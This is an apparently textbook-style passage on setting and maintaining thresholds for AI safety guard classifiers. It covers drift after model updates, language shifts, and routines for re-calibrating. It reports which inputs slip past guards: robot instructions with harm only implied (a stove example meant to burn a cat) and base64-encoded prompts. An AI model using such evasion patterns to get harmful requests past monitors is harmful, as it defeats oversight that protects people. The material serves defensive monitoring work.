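New traffic can also make a threshold too high. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested whether guards built for chat can screen instructions to a kitchen robot. They first set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. The robot instructions asked for ordinary tasks but gave harmful reasons for them, at three levels of explicitness.

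For example, one instruction asks the robot to turn on the stove. In the first, implied version, the speaker mentions that the cat always jumps onto the stovetop and needs to learn not to. The second version adds that the hot surface will burn the cat's paws, and in the third, the speaker says they want to burn its paws.

Karne and Balaji then set new thresholds on 71 harmless robot instructions, so that each guard flagged exactly one of them. The table shows the share of harmful instructions flagged before and after, with 51 instructions in each column:

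| Guard | Harm implied | Harm stated as a fact | Harmful aim announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 6% → 27% | 33% → 84% | 92% → 98% |
| WildGuard | 0% → 33% | 0% → 53% | 98% → 100% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% → 4% | 2% → 14% | 94% → 100% |

The new thresholds helped most where the ranking was already good. When the harm was stated as a fact, all three guards had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.98 against harmless instructions with similar wording. For implied harm, ROC-AUC was between 0.74 and 0.95, and most of these instructions still got past the guards. Human annotators, however, recognised the harm in 82% of the implied versions.

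The figures after the arrows are very uncertain because each threshold depends on one or two of the 71 harmless instructions. Lowering Qwen3Guard's threshold just enough to flag two harmless instructions instead of one reduces the share of fact-stating instructions that the robot carried out without a flag from 85% to 19%. The 85% figure has a 95% interval of 5% to 98%.

The formula from the section on false-alarm budgets leads to the same conclusion. If the threshold is set at the highest of 71 harmless scores, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04% to 5.1%. In the running example, that range corresponds to recall between 0.08 and 0.64. A sample of 71 can show that a threshold is badly wrong, but it is too small to set the new one precisely.

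### Differences between languages

HaloGuard's results showed that a multilingual guard can meet its budget on average but miss it in individual languages. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Navya, 2026) studied this with an ordinary text classifier that sorts news in 16 African languages into seven topics. The classifier keeps every topic it rates as plausible and sends the article to a person unless there is exactly one.

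A single threshold for all languages was meant to keep the right topic for 90% of articles. It did so on average, but for only 77.5% of Somali articles. Setting a separate threshold for each language brought every language to between 89% and 91%, but it also raised the share of Somali articles sent to a person from 9.5% to 43%.

Vangala and Navya conclude that 100 to 200 labelled examples per language are enough. That is reasonable for an error rate of 10%, but a guard limited to a 1% false-alarm rate needs about ten times as many harmless texts to measure that rate with the same relative precision.

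People also mix languages within a message. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) tuned a hate-speech detector's two thresholds on English posts. They then tested it on 3,017 posts in English and on versions of the same posts in a mix of Tamil and English:

| | English | Tamil-English mix |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a reviewer | 13.8% | 29.7% |
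| Harmless posts flagged automatically | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| Hateful posts allowed automatically | 4.0% | 1.1% |

The mixed versions mainly caused more false alarms and more work for reviewers, and no more hate got through. One automatic process generated all the mixed versions, so real mixed posts could give different results.

An apparent language effect can come from the choice of texts. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. A company that the vendor had engaged paid for the study. The false-positive rate was 1.3% on English texts, 4.3% on texts originally written in Ukrainian, and 0.8% on Ukrainian translations of English texts. The confidence intervals for the first two rates overlapped. All seven false positives on the original Ukrainian texts were deliberately difficult cases that differed from a harmful message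 by a few words.

The gap between original and translated Ukrainian is a reason not to test a guard only on translations. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the multilingual training data for newer guards comes largely from machine translation of English, so a translated test set may resemble that data more than real messages do.

A new threshold helps only if the guard still generally ranks harmful texts above harmless ones when the form of the text changes. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) found that paraphrasing and translating prompts lowered F1 at a fixed threshold more than ROC-AUC, so a new threshold could recover much of the loss. Encoding both harmful and harmless prompts in base64, which turns text into an unreadable string of characters, damaged the ranking as well as F1.

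### When the model behind the scores changes

Some guards take the internal activations of the chat model they protect as input. When the developer updates the chat model, these inputs change even if the guard stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect on a linear probe, which works much like a single sigmoid head.

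They trained each probe on the old version of a model and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran the same probe, with the same threshold and test prompts, on the new version. The study covers 16 public updates, two of them on two datasets, for 18 cases in all. Here are six of them:

| Update | New false-positive rate ÷ old | Recall | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to Instruct | 17.4 | 0.40 → 0.79 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
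| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruction-tuned | 6.8 | 0.41 → 0.68 | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 0.71 → 0.90 | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, first to second fine-tuned version | 1.05 | 0.83 → 0.84 | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 0.74 → 0.37 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table is slightly higher because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the prompts. Across all 18 cases, the rate at least doubled in ten, fell by at least half in one, and changed by less than that in the other seven. ROC-AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and a check based on it flagged none of the cases.

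The failure in the last row is more dangerous than the one in the first because it is harder to notice. Users would soon complain about a guard that blocks 15% of harmless prompts, but a guard that has lost half its recall produces fewer complaints than before.

The false-positive rate at least doubled after eight of the nine updates in the first half of the study, most of which turned a base model into a chat model. It changed that much after only three of the nine updates in the second half, most of which were to models that already followed instructions. The two halves also formatted the prompts differently, so it is unclear whether the type of update explains the difference.

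#### How a shift or a spread moves the threshold

Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ the same after it. If the update shifts and stretches all the scores without changing their order, the unchanged threshold $T$ now flags the texts that a different threshold would have flagged before:

$$T' = \mu_0 + (T - \mu_1)\,\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}$$

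In the running example, $\mu_0$ is 0, $\sigma_0$ is 1 and $T$ is 2.33. Suppose an update raises every signal by 1.3. The threshold then has the same effect as a threshold of 1.03 before the update, so the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 15% and recall rises from 0.37 to 0.83. Multiplying every signal by 2.26 would have the same effect. Either change moves the guard to another point on the same ROC curve.

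The first row of the table shows a similar case. That probe started with a ROC-AUC of 0.917 and a recall of 0.396, much like the running example, and ended at 15.12% and 0.791.

Shire and Kim tested the explanation on 63 combinations of a model update and a layer. The new mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores accounted for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of the combinations, compared with 73.0% for the new mean alone. Among the 22 combinations where the rate had clearly moved, using both accounted for the change in 77% and using the mean alone in 41%, which is a reason for operators to check the standard deviation as well as the mean.

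Thresholds set for stricter false-positive budgets hold less well after deployment. In the running example, raising every signal by 0.5 multiplies a false-positive rate of 5% by 2.5, a rate of 1% by 3.4 and a rate of 0.1% by 4.8. In Shire and Kim's tests, the rate doubled in ten of the 18 cases with a 1% target and in five with a 5% target.

These results come from linear probes on open models with at most nine billion parameters. A guard with its own encoder, such as Bielik Guard, doesn't change when the chat model does, but retraining it can shift its scores in the same way. LionGuard 2 is more exposed to such shifts because its heads use an embedding model from OpenAI.

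#### Updates to a hosted service

A customer of a hosted guard may not notice an update. During Tuzhykov's study, new releases of Tuteliq Detect came out almost daily. One release changed only the software around the model, but recall rose by 3.8 percentage points, to 94.3%, and false alarms rose from 1.6% to 2.4% of harmless texts. In the later test, the service also received information about where many of the messages came from, but recall rose even more on messages without this information, so the new release is the more likely cause.

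Tuzhykov advises customers to record the release identifier with every decision. Repeated runs also help in judging whether a change is real, because 3.2% of the texts got different decisions across three runs on the same release.

### Re-setting the threshold after an update

Developers can correct the threshold by scoring stored harmless prompts with the new model and choosing a new threshold from the ranked scores. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts in the nine cases from the first half of their study. The average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

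Re-setting the threshold doesn't necessarily restore recall. In the Mistral case with the largest rise, recall on harmful prompts was 40% before the update. After the update, it was 79% at the old threshold and 35% at the new one. On another dataset, recall fell from 71% before the same update to 63% after the threshold was re-set. The updated model ranks the highest-scoring texts a little differently, and changing the threshold doesn't affect their order.

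Without labels, a team can set the new threshold so that the guard flags the same share of traffic as before. This works if prevalence stays the same, but if harm becomes more common, recall falls because the threshold has to rise to keep the flagged share constant. When Shire and Kim raised the share of harmful prompts from 1% to 5% between the two samples, recall fell to between 20% and 32%. In the running example, it would fall from 0.37 to 0.22.

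Re-setting thresholds is harder to organise when many systems use the same scores, each with its own threshold. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) suggests converting the scores of every release to a fixed scale based on false-positive rates. On this scale, 0.3 always means that 1% of harmless inputs score at least as high, 0.5 means 0.1%, and 0.7 means 0.01%. Teams can then keep their thresholds when the model changes.

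In a test on credit card fraud, the measured rates were within 2.3% of their targets, for targets as low as 0.1%. But the converted scores are not probabilities of harm, so they can't be used with the cost rule.

### A maintenance routine

These findings suggest a routine that costs little once the two test sets exist:

1. **Store a harmless set.** Take at least 1,000 harmless texts from real traffic for a 1% budget, and preferably 10,000. Record the language of each. Keep the texts themselves, because old scores are useless for testing a new model.
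2. **Store a labelled harmful set.** Cover every category and important language, and keep both sets out of training.
3. **Score both sets before each update goes live.** Count how many harmless texts reach the current threshold, for each head and for the overall verdict.
4. **Re-set the threshold on the harmless scores.** Use the same rule and budget as before.
5. **Measure recall by category at the new threshold.** If an important category has lost too much, keep the old version or retrain the guard.
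6. **Repeat the test on fresh traffic between updates.** Replace old texts in the harmless set as users and topics change.

In step 3, counting flags works well. Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 combinations of update and layer. Counting flags on the stored harmless prompts detected 93.6% of the combinations where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and raised no alarm for 88.6% of the others. The check based on ROC-AUC detected only 1.9%. A general statistical test for any change in the scores detected 96.6%, but it also raised an alarm for almost half of the updates that had not changed the false-positive rate that much.

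Measuring recall by category takes more harmful texts than many operators have. With 50 texts in a category and a recall of 37%, the uncertainty is about 13 percentage points either way. Testing the old and new versions of the guard on the same texts helps, because the operator can see which texts the old version caught and the new one misses.

Step 6 is necessary because a stored set represents the traffic of the day it was collected. Scoring the stored set and a fresh sample with the same guard helps show whether the traffic or the model changed. If the guard still flags 1% of the stored texts but 3% of the fresh harmless ones, the traffic has changed. If the flag rate on the stored texts jumped at the last model update, the update caused the change.

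### What an operator can check without new labels

| Question | After a model update | After a change in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Has the false-positive rate changed? | Stored harmless set, no new labels | Labels for flagged texts |
| Has recall changed on known kinds of harm? | Stored harmful set, no new labels | Labels for new examples |
| Has recall changed on new kinds of harm? | Labels for new examples | Labels for new examples |
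| Has precision changed? | Labels for flagged texts | Labels for flagged texts |

Reviewers can estimate the false-positive rate on new traffic by labelling only the texts the guard flags. Suppose the running example's guard screens 10,000 new texts, 100 of them harmful. It flags about 136, and reviewers find that 99 of these are harmless. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, dividing 99 by all 10,000 texts gives 0.99%, close to the true rate of 1% (99 of the 9,900 harmless texts).

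Recall is much harder to measure. The 63 harmful texts that the guard missed are scattered among the 9,864 it passed, about one in 157. Reviewers can find some of them by starting with the texts that scored just below the threshold. But texts containing a new kind of harm that the guard doesn't recognise may score close to zero, and then only user reports, outside investigations or a large random sample are likely to reveal them.
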